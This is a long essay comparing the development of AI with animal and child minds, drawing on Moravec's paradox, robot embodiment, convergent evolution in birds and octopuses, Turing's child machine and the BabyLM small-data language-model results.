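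In Hoffmann and Patni's history, these systems developed in nearly the reverse order of evolution, starting with language and planning, then adding sight, and finally movement. In 2022, researchers began by using language models to plan what a robot should do. They next added vision models that described the scene in words, then had language models write the code for the movements, and finally merged these parts into single networks.

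Machines could already move skilfully before this. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas became agile through careful engineering and software that calculates the effects of possible movements a short way ahead. Hoffmann and Patni note that AI and robotics developed largely separately for decades. Researchers therefore built movement and reasoning into separate systems, and the machines that moved well did not develop the ability to reason. Researchers eventually combined the two mostly by connecting language models to robots.

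### A big brain on a simple body

Hoffmann and Patni call these robots "weakly embodied". They argue that the body of a robot arm with a camera contributes little to perception and control, whereas an animal's body contributes a great deal. For example, the light-sensing units in a housefly's eye are packed more densely towards the front. When the fly moves forward, things to the side sweep across its view faster than things ahead. The uneven spacing compensates, so the fly can use the same motion-detecting circuit all over its eye. Some machines can walk without sensors, a controller or a motor because of the shape and weight of their legs.

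Robots that run on large models rarely have such advantages. The models expect ordinary camera images, so an engineer can't just swap in an eye like the fly's. The models also set a gripper's position without accounting for its joints or the forces on it, so they can't make use of a springy arm. Information usually travels from camera to motors in one loop at one speed, while an animal has many loops running at different speeds. Researchers have trained a single network to control arms, flying drones and four-legged robots, but Hoffmann and Patni think this worked only because the designers had reduced every body to a few coordinates.

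Hoffmann and Patni were writing about systems from 2022 to 2024, and some of their points are now out of date. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the new model controls whole humanoids, including their fingers and balance, which takes many more than seven numbers. But the company also advertises that the model can control robots of any shape or size. Hoffmann and Patni hold that different bodies need different brains, so to them this would suggest that the body still has little influence on how the controller is organised.

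A more elaborate body may even make tasks harder. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for an earlier version of the model. With simple grippers, success rates ranged from 74% to 90%. With five-fingered hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, and it tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but an animal's hand is supposed to make such jobs easier.

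In the practice episodes of Artificial Analysis' test, the models learned by acting, as Hoffmann and Patni recommend, but only the notes and code that each model had written carried over to the scored episodes. A child who practises pouring water, by contrast, learns through changes in the brain. If a robot can acquire skills by writing instructions to itself, then learning to move does not automatically give a machine an animal's way of controlling movement, contrary to the assumption behind the order argument.

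### Did anyone test the paradox fairly?

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox as a general law. A test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. AI researchers instead talk about the tasks that interest them. They ignore thousands that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

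Suppose, for example, that there are 100 tasks: 25 easy for both people and machines, 25 hard for both, 25 hard only for people and 25 hard only for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. But if researchers discuss only the last 50, every task they consider will be hard for one group and easy for the other.

This is a good objection to treating the paradox as a law, and a reason not to use it to predict which job machines will learn next. It is weaker against Moravec's original sentence, which named particular abilities and was right about them in 1988. Nor does it refute the more modest claim in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for AI. The order argument doesn't need a general law either, because it concerns whether one particular ability has to come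 before another, and a single clear counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't.

### Why did the abilities arrive in this order?

Moravec argued that the earlier a skill evolved, the harder it is to reproduce in machines, and the early history of artificial intelligence fits this explanation. Erdil points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

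Early programs could reason before machines learned to recognise objects, but people had written those programs' rules by hand. Once machines had to learn their abilities from examples, sight came before reasoning. Narayanan dates the breakthrough in recognising objects in images to around 2012 or 2013. That was roughly a decade before networks could reason through a wide range of problems in words. Animals, too, could see before any could talk, though the gap was hundreds of millions of years.

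Labelling a photograph involves much less than what an animal does when it looks where it is going, as a defender of Moravec can point out, and this may be why good image recognition didn't immediately produce good robots. But recognition was one of the old, effortless abilities that people cited as examples of the paradox until machines could do it.

The breakthrough does support Moravec's argument, made as early as 1976, that vision takes a lot of computing, even if vision's evolutionary age is a poor guide to when machines would learn it. According to Narayanan, researchers had most of the ideas behind today's networks by the 1980s but had no practical way to run them on a large scale until they began using graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once.

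The supply of training examples explains more of the sequence, including why image recognition and language both arrived before skilled robotic hands. The internet already held huge numbers of photographs, which people could label, and even more text, which needs no labels because models can learn from it by predicting the next word. Robots had no similar source of examples. Hoffmann and Patni say that the data from real robots are "nothing compared to" the text and images online, and that there is "no touch on the Internet".

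That explanation must be incomplete, though. Nobody had written down a proof of the Navier–Stokes result for a model to copy, and the fastest recent gains in robot control have come from general models rather than ones trained mainly on robot data. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra used visual input to control a two-armed robot and picked the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on an easier version of the test. Its general training evidently helped, but it also needed visual input.

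Fast, automatic checking helps to explain AI's success with mathematical proofs. Narayanan suggests that AI gets good at chess because every game gives a quick and accurate result, whereas no system can write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are sound. Software can also check each step of a mathematical proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep only what works. Legal and mathematical reasoning are both very recent in evolutionary terms, so if AI advances faster in one than in the other, their age can't be the reason.

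In January 2026, Narayanan was also sceptical that AI would soon reason better than people in open-ended fields. Mathematics has since been much less of an obstacle than that scepticism might suggest, but it is also the field where checking is easiest. The 2026 proofs therefore support the explanation, even though they show that machine reasoning can go well beyond narrow games.

Robots are also at a disadvantage because their attempts take time and money. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. To give a robot that much practice in the same time, a laboratory would need 10,000 robots and enough dishes for all of them. Toropov reports that each attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost about $5, even with one robot that was already in place.

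A simulator avoids broken dishes and can check automatically whether a plate is in the rack. The models in Artificial Analysis' test still failed at the task, so the price of hardware can't explain everything. But they had only five practice episodes, far less than a century of trial and error. Reasoning most likely moved ahead because text was plentiful and answers in some fields were easy to check, while robots had few examples to learn from and practice was expensive. How long ago each ability evolved adds little to this explanation.

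### Reasoning did not have to wait for movement

Machines wrote proofs at the highest level of human mathematics while they were still unable to load a dishwasher. Skilled movement is therefore not a precondition for abstract reasoning, contrary to the argument that artificial intelligence must develop in the order that evolution did.

A defender can narrow the claim to reasoning about the physical world, which mathematics tests poorly. Narayanan, though critical of the paradox, similarly speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese article about another simulated robot test, gives this some support. In one scene, a general model recognised a cooking pot but failed to lift it because it gripped it awkwardly. It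 lacked something that people learn by handling pots. After receiving a hint to hold the handles, however, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands, so the verbal hint made up for the missing experience.

The people who wrote those words had picked up pots, and this is the strongest remaining support for the order argument. Nobody has built a machine with no access to human knowledge, so the history of AI can't show whether such a machine would have to move before it could reason broadly. The closest example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games by playing against itself. Zador and colleagues count it as a partial exception to the rule that AI learns passively from fixed data. AlphaZero had no body and no human games to copy, and it reasoned very well, but only within rules that people had given it.

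The shared-problem argument is also unaffected, because it doesn't depend on which ability comes first. If there are only a few good ways to handle a wet plate or a crumpled shirt, a robot that began with language may still control its hands much as an animal does.

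## Do minds that evolved separately resemble one another?

Several groups of animals became clever long after their lineages had split. Comparing them helps us test the shared-problem argument, that minds facing the same world arrive at similar solutions. We can't rerun evolution to see whether it produces the same kind of mind, so this comparison is the nearest thing we have to a repeated experiment.

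Two animals can behave alike, go through similar mental steps, or have similar brain wiring. Similar behaviour is the easiest to observe, but as the child and the calculator showed, it is weak evidence of the other two.

### Crows, parrots and apes

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals later evolved a neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons that biologists long thought necessary for advanced cognition. Birds have no neocortex, and much of their forebrain looks like unlayered clumps of cells. A crow's or parrot's brain weighs at most about 25 grams, compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee's.

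*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) argues that crows and parrots nevertheless match the great apes in cognition. Ravens will turn down a small reward for a tool or token that they can use or trade the next day to get a larger one. New Caledonian crows keep track of tools they can't see while planning a sequence of steps. On a set of tests designed for primates, ravens did as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except spatial skills.

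Shared errors are better evidence of a shared mental procedure than shared successes, because there may be many ways to get a task right. Pigeons, like monkeys, find it harder to tell two numbers apart when the numbers are close, and the difference they need grows in proportion to the numbers. An animal that can only just tell 4 dots from 6 will need about 12 dots to tell them from 8. Young corvids, the family that includes crows and ravens, go through the same stages as children in learning that hidden objects still exist, and make the same errors on the way.

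But a shared procedure need not have evolved twice. If pigeons and monkeys both judge numbers this way, they may have inherited the procedure from their common ancestor. The abilities that set corvids apart from other birds are better candidates for convergence. Pigeons need more examples than corvids to learn an abstract rule and have more trouble applying it to new things.

Small bird brains can do so much partly because birds pack in about twice as many neurons per unit of volume as primates. That doesn't fully explain it, though. The pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, has about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven and 7.4 billion in a chimpanzee. Güntürkün and colleagues think four other features of the wiring matter, and that birds and mammals evolved them separately:

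- many pallial neurons that sit between the senses and the control of movement
- an area that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning
- a dense supply of the chemical messenger dopamine to the areas in between
- flexible patterns of activity that hold information in working memory

Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, also describe convergence between crows and primates in the circuits and molecules behind working memory. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest these features may be "hard to replace" in any brain capable of complex cognition. Two lineages are weak evidence for that. Octopuses also have no pallium, so the list as it stands can't apply to every intelligent animal.

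### The same circuit, built differently

In both birds and mammals, sensory information passes through a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The second combines them with other information, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. In the 1960s, the anatomist Harvey Karten mapped these circuits in birds and concluded that both groups had inherited them from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because they grow from different parts of the pallium. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the two camps disagreed for decades, each using its own method.

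Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two kinds of evidence. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, to see when each part of the circuit appeared. In the chick's main sensory region, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in the mouse other neurons form before them and those that combine information form last. The chick's region also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. Geckos have one circuit that forms in the mouse's order and another that forms in the chick's.

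The researchers then simulated the growth of both circuits, adding neurons in the order each animal does. The two simulations produced similar spontaneous activity, which suggests that adding neurons in a different order can still lead to similar function. But the simulated neurons had largely random connections, so this doesn't show that the finished circuits compute the same thing.

Bird brains contain both old and new cell types. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that excitatory neurons, which activate others, have diverged outside the hippocampal regions. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025) compares the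 stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. It also found that the inhibitory neurons were very similar. The similarity of the excitatory neurons varied, and some bird types were quite close to neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

Birds and mammals have similar circuit layouts, but they build them in different places, in a different order, and partly from different cells. Researchers still dispute whether the layout evolved twice. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that animals that inherit a circuit will also build it the same way, but descendants could in principle keep a circuit while its development changes. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary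 blueprints* (2026) still describes the correspondence between forebrain regions as a subject of long-standing debate.

If the layout did evolve twice, that is good evidence for the shared-problem argument, because two developmental routes led to the same design. It supports less well the view that a machine must be built in a particular order to end up like us. Although the order in which an embryo forms its neurons is not the order in which a lineage gained its abilities, the result here depended rather little on the route.

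### An octopus's arms

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Earthworms descend from it too. An octopus now has about 500 million neurons, similar to a dog.

An octopus's neurons are distributed very differently from a dog's. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022), three-fifths of them are in the arms, though other estimates put the share nearer to two-thirds. The central brain has only 45 to 50 million, and the optic lobes, which process what the eyes see, have about 150 million. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, optic lobes and arms, compared with about a million in a single human optic nerve. That is one fibre for every 10,000 neurons in the arms.

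With so few connections, the brain can hardly direct every movement. It selects an action and starts or stops it, and the arms control the details. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* (2022) explains that each arm has 200 to 300 suckers, and that a cluster of neurons at the base of each sucker combines touch and taste with control of the nearby muscles. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* (2025) describes how a hunting octopus uses its eyes to find a promising spot, then pushes several arms into crevices it can't see into and identifies the prey by feel and taste.

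Vertebrates also leave some details to local circuits, such as the spinal circuits that produce the rhythm of walking, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one.

Octopuses and vertebrates are more alike in behaviour. Octopuses can learn to navigate mazes and unscrew jars for a reward, although *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives* (2021) calls them slow learners. Cuttlefish, their close relatives, can remember the circumstances in which they learned something. *Time in mind* (2026) describes experiments in which the same cue leads to different outcomes in different settings. After a delay, the animal sees identical cues and can choose correctly only if it remembers where and under what conditions it learned about them. Mammals rely on the hippocampus for such memories, but cuttlefish don't have one.

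Moravec took the octopus as evidence that a roaming life produces intelligence, and vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish) do seem to have converged in behaviour. We know much less about whether they go through the same mental steps. Their wiring has converged only in part. Solé and Seoane (2022) point out in *Evolution of brains and computers* that octopus brains have layered maps somewhat like those in a cortex, but the octopus's semi-independent arms have no close equivalent in a crow or a person.

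### A rule in a very small brain

A honeybee has just under a million neurons, and an octopus has about 500 times as many. Yet bees can learn rules about sameness and difference that carry over from one sense to another, according to an essay on animal minds and AI in the magazine Asterisk. If a bee that has learned to fly to whichever colour matches one it has just seen then picks the matching smell without further training, the rule it learned can't be about any particular colour. Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex also understood "same" and "different", and could answer questions about them.

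The bee and the parrot both solve a problem that sounds abstract, but they may do it in different ways. Neurons often respond less strongly to a repeated stimulus. If a bee's neurons do this for both colours and smells, the bee could find the match by going wherever the response is weakest, without anything like the thought "these two are the same". A parrot that answers a spoken question about two objects must also connect the comparison to a word. We may therefore know that two animals have learned the same rule and still know little about how their minds work.

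### What does our own existence show?

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce, and engineers should be able to create AI. Shulman and Bostrom examined this argument.

"How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" compares two possibilities. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level minds, and such minds evolve on most planets with life. In "Hard Intelligence", they evolve on only one living planet in $10^{1000}$. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't tell how hard it is for intelligence to evolve from the fact alone that it evolved on Earth.

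How much we can infer from our existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin, then creates 10 people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Before you know your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that your number is between 1 and 10, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, since everyone would have such a number after heads but only 1% would after tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. You therefore start with tails 100 times as likely as heads, and learning that your number is between 1 and 10 brings you back to even odds.

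Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of $10^{1000}$, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom accept that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little. If we use only the Self-Sampling Assumption and count ourselves among evolved intelligent beings, our existence favours neither possibility.

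Octopuses and crows are better evidence, because a civilisation could easily have evolved on a planet without them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans didn't need in order to evolve. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation appears on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours, finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Octopuses similarly suggest that getting from simple nervous systems to learning, memory and tool use did not take extraordinary luck.

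No other living animal has reached a human level, so convergence can't tell us how hard the last stretch was. (The first species to get there may also prevent others from following, as humans have driven many animals to extinction.) Shulman and Bostrom therefore turn to timing. Suppose intelligence required *n* steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all *n* happen in time, the share that finish by time *t* in a habitable period of length *T* is

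$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven steps, the share is $0.8^7$, or 21%. With twenty, it is about 1%, so there were probably not many such steps. The model also makes it very likely that at most one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

### Easy to evolve, but in how many ways?

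How hard intelligence is to evolve is a separate question from how intelligent minds are organised. Shulman and Bostrom note that the argument from evolution leaves open whether engineers will take a similar path. They quote Moravec's comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people achieved it. The aircraft people went on to build, such as airliners, fly without flapping their wings.

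Intelligence might have been easy to evolve because there was one good design that was easy to find, which machines may well find too. It might also have been easy because many designs work, in which case machines could arrive at one that no animal has. Shulman and Bostrom describe Non-hard Intelligence as reflecting "many simple, easily-discoverable algorithms". If that is why intelligence evolved repeatedly, its repeated evolution is a reason to expect minds to vary. If intelligence were instead a very hard problem with only one solution, few minds would evolve, but they would be alike.

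Structure also matters when judging how hard it is to produce a mind like ours. A crow may behave intelligently by using a procedure that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as the methods of early chess programs were of little use for anything else. If so, we would learn little about that difficulty even from the repeated evolution of crow-like intelligence.

### How independent were the experiments?

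These lineages started with shared biology. Shulman and Bostrom take nervous systems to have evolved only once, so their origin could have been an extraordinarily lucky event from which all clever animals benefit. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, both inherited from a common ancestor.

Inheritance probably explains a good deal about how brains are wired. Birds and mammals inherited a pallium, a thalamus and most of their inhibitory neurons, and their circuits are strikingly similar. Octopuses share much less with us, and their nervous systems differ much more from ours. If the problems a brain has to solve were all that determined its structure, ancestry shouldn't matter so much. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain among vertebrates, but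 that outside them "it's a wild west". Inheritance can't explain everything, though, since earthworms and clams also have neurons but aren't known to solve problems such as opening a jar.

Machines are even further removed, although their designers loosely based the artificial neuron on the real one. Solé and Seoane offer some evidence that this unit is a general solution and not just an inheritance. The gene networks that control a cell contain no neurons, but they also tend to respond once their combined inputs pass a threshold. That makes it less surprising that threshold-like units work well in machines, but networks of such units can be organised in many different ways.

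Crows, octopuses and bees all move around, look for food and die if they don't find enough. *Time in mind* reports that researchers generally attribute the similarities between corvids and apes to such pressures, including food that varies from place to place and complicated social lives. A language model in a data centre doesn't have to find food or avoid predators. This seriously limits what we can learn about it from animals, and it fits the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, according to which minds resemble each other to the extent that their worlds overlap. The limit is less serious for a robot that must find its way around, save its battery and deal with rivals.

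Some constraints apply to machines of every kind. Solé and Seoane describe a rule, first found in computer chips, for how many connections link a group of *N* elements to the rest of the system. In both chips and brains, the number grows roughly as $N^{0.8}$, so doubling the group multiplies its outside connections by only about 1.7. Engineering and evolution both seem to have produced mostly local wiring. But we can infer little about how a program is organised from the layout of the chip it runs on, because two very different AI systems can use the same processors.

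The sample is also small, and researchers did not choose it at random. Harrington, Biondi and Lambert (2025), in *Rethinking raptors*, write that knowledge of bird cognition still comes largely from parrots and corvids. The Asterisk essay adds that scientists prefer to study animals they already expect to be interesting, and that surprising abilities are easier to publish than failures. Researchers also tend to look for abilities that people have. Gibbons seemed unable to use tools laid on the ground, because their hands are built for swinging through trees, but they easily used tools hung from a branch. Scientists eventually noticed the mistake because they knew what tool use looks like, but an ability with no human counterpart would be much easier to miss.

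Even one octopus is some evidence that minds can be organised in unfamiliar ways, but a sample of a few related animals is too small to establish that machines will share our basic organisation.

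## Does a mind need a body and a childhood?

Children learn to see, reach and walk before they learn to argue. The developmental argument is based on this sequence within one lifetime, which is separate from the order in which abilities evolved. According to the argument, a mind grows by acting on the world through a body, so a machine that never had such a childhood will lack something.

People disagree about what an artificial mind without a body will lack. Some think that nothing can be intelligent without a body. Others think only that a body makes learning more efficient, and that this is why a child needs far fewer examples than a machine. A third group thinks that a mind without a body may be very clever but won't be human-like. Someone who rejects the first claim can still accept the other two.

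### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to build a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that sixty programmers, each writing about a thousand digits a day as he did, would need fifty years to write the whole program by hand, if they discarded nothing. He therefore suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

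The first child program would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would teach it, see how it did, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with changes to the program as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

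Rewards and punishments would be part of the teaching, but Turing saw that they carry very little information. Suppose a pupil has to discover a 200-word poem by guessing, and each word is one of about 1,000. Finding each word takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so the whole poem takes about 2,000. A teacher could recite it in two minutes. Turing concluded that the machine also needs a language for receiving instructions.

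Turing was less concerned about the machine's body. It would have no legs and possibly no eyes, but he thought the deafblind writer Helen Keller had shown that education needs only some means of communication in both directions. Her example is weaker than it seems, because she could see and hear until an illness at 19 months. She also still learned through her body, as her teacher spelled words into her hand while she touched the things they named.

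At the end of the essay, Turing describes another approach, which is to give the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought researchers should try both.

Language models are closer to Turing's first approach. They start with little built-in knowledge, and, as Turing predicted of the machine's teacher, their developers often don't know what is going on inside them. But he assumed that the machine would need about as much teaching as a child, and before anyone starts to correct a language model, it has read vastly more words than any child hears.

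### From grasping to thinking

The best-known version of the developmental argument comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget. In his account, children spend roughly their first two years in a "sensorimotor" stage, when they know things mainly by what they can do with them. An infant who happens to kick a hanging toy and sees it shake will kick again to repeat the effect. If someone covers a toy with a cloth, a six-month-old usually doesn't search for it. A ten-month-old does, but may keep searching in the first hiding place after watching someone move the toy to a second. By about two, children can work out where a toy must be without trying every place. Piaget thought they had learned to carry out actions in their heads, much as Llinás later described thought as internalized movement.

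To search for a toy, however, an infant must be able to control its arms as well as believe the toy is still there. Later researchers instead measured how long infants looked at events. Infants only a few months old looked longer when one object seemed to pass through the place where another was hidden, which many psychologists take as a sign of surprise. If they are right, infants expect hidden objects to persist well before they can search for them. Children born without arms or legs can also grow up to think and speak normally, so reaching and grasping can't be essential. But these children still turn their heads, watch what interests them and get other people to fetch things.

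Around 2000, some roboticists began trying to give machines a childhood. In their field, developmental robotics, a robot has to learn tasks that its engineers did not foresee and build new skills on old ones. Trying movements at random would take far too long, so researchers narrow the search. One method, artificial curiosity, rewards the robot when its predictions improve. The robot therefore stops watching a blank wall, which it can already predict, and television static, which it can never predict. Another method locks some of the robot's joints or blurs its vision at first, then removes these limits as the robot improves, roughly the way an infant's physical limits ease as its body matures.

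Some of these robots also learn from people. *Interactive Language Learning by Robots* studies the transition from babbling to word forms, using a robot that produces syllables and adjusts them through conversation with a human teacher. But experiments in the field have rarely lasted more than a few days, while an infant practises for thousands of hours, so no experiment has yet run long enough to test what Piaget believed.

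### The kitten that went along for the ride

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal must act in order to learn to see. They raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that the kittens spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, pulling a small basket that carried the other. Both saw much the same things, but only the first kitten could change its view by walking.

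Held and Hein then put each kitten on a "visual cliff", a platform with glass on either side. On one side a patterned surface lay just under the glass, and on the other it lay far below. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side, but the passive kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

To test whether the passive kittens had merely become timid or sluggish, Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they rode. The same kitten later passed the tests with the first eye and failed them with the second, so a general reluctance to move could not explain the failure. Held found something similar in people who wore prisms that shifted their view sideways. They adapted if they walked about, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. Adaptation seemed to depend on practice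 at the particular movement whose visual effects had changed.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating some of these results, especially those of the kitten study. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues let passive kittens watch toy cars race round a track. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, although they had not walked. Kittens with the same amount of light but nothing interesting to look at did not. Held and Hein's passive kittens may therefore have failed because they had nothing interesting to watch, not because they hadn't walked.

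The experiment therefore gives modest support to the view that action helps an animal connect what it sees with how to move. It is poor evidence that intelligence needs a body, because all the kittens had bodies and nobody tested whether they could reason. The passive kittens lacked a certain kind of experience, and attention may have been able to supply part of it.

### A child's share of words

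Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, compares figures like this with the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 model. At three-quarters of a word per token, a child hearing about 27,000 words a day would need about 105,000 years to hear that much. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take the same child about 2.7 million years to hear.

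The comparison is a little unfair, because the machine can also write software and summarise case law in several languages, which no five-year-old can do. The BabyLM organisers therefore ask what a network can learn from roughly the amount of language a child receives. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and since 2025 they have been limited to about ten passes through the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the official English text for 2026, which includes 28 million words of speech to children, along with children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and conversations.

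The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". A network gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score a little under 90%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT from 2024, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best scores in that year's three official languages, as of 6 May 2026, were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese.

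These scores are respectable, but the networks do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Children master this, although moving the first "is" would work for most of the simple sentences they hear. Bazin and colleagues report that small networks do barely better than guessing on such questions, whether they train on 10 million words or 50 million.

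Networks trained at this scale also learn much less about the world than about grammar. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) gives scores for one network design, with 705 million weights, after training on two amounts of the 2026 text. In the world-knowledge test, the network picks which of two sentences makes sense in context. In the object test, it reads about someone moving things between boxes and picks what a box now contains. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the object test with five options, so guessing would score 20%.

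| Training text | Grammar | World knowledge | Contents of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 70.3% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 37 million words | 75.0% | 51.9% | 16.4% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% |

More text improved the network's grammar, but left its knowledge of the world close to guesswork. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a top world-knowledge score of only 59.5%, even among entries trained on up to 100 million words. We might expect a body to help with this sort of knowledge, since a toddler who has put toys into boxes has some idea of what is in them.

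### Would a body make learning cheaper?

To try to find out, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a baby called Sam wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months (*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*). The recordings contained over 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. If Sam was awake for ten or eleven hours a day, the camera recorded about 1% of his waking life during those months.

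One part of the network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for the words. Training made the two lists more alike when the words and the picture came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the lists for the word and the sight gradually become similar. Vong and colleagues found that the network learned many of the words for things in Sam's daily life and could apply some of them to new pictures. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models could generalise from less input than they get.

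The network had no body, but it benefited from Sam's. He turned towards things that interested him, and adults named what he was looking at or holding. Like the kitten in the basket, the network did not act, but it learned the names of things from data that an active child had selected. A body may therefore make learning easier partly by providing good examples, and a machine without a body can learn from the same examples.

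Captioned images alone haven't made grammar easier for networks to learn. In 2024 and 2025, the BabyLM competition had a category for networks that learned from captioned images as well as text, and Choshen and colleagues report that none of the entries beat the organisers' baseline models. In 2025 the only entry averaged 49.0 on the language tests, while the two image baselines averaged about 55 and the best text-only baseline averaged 63.0. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image data held entrants back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a childhood, because the learner can't pick up a pictured object or ask what it is called.

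Imitating other parts of childhood has had mixed results too:

- **Simple sentences first.** Many entrants gave their networks easy text before hard text, and this did not consistently help. Letting the network's own predictions decide what it should practise worked better.
- **Speech to children.** A network that trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as one that trained on Wikipedia.
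- **A teacher.** In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues let a larger model correct or grade what the small one wrote. The winning entry's teacher scored its stories for coherence, readability and creativity. None of these entries beat the best models that had only read.

Bazin and colleagues take the second result as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. It could also mean that BLiMP doesn't measure whatever children gain from being spoken to. In either case, training a network on a child's reading material is not enough to make it learn the way children do.

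A body is also only one possible reason why children need so few words to learn a language. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars, and that they must therefore be born with constraints that rule most of them out. If so, a machine with the right constraints might learn a language from few words without a body. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute Chomsky's argument nor prove it.

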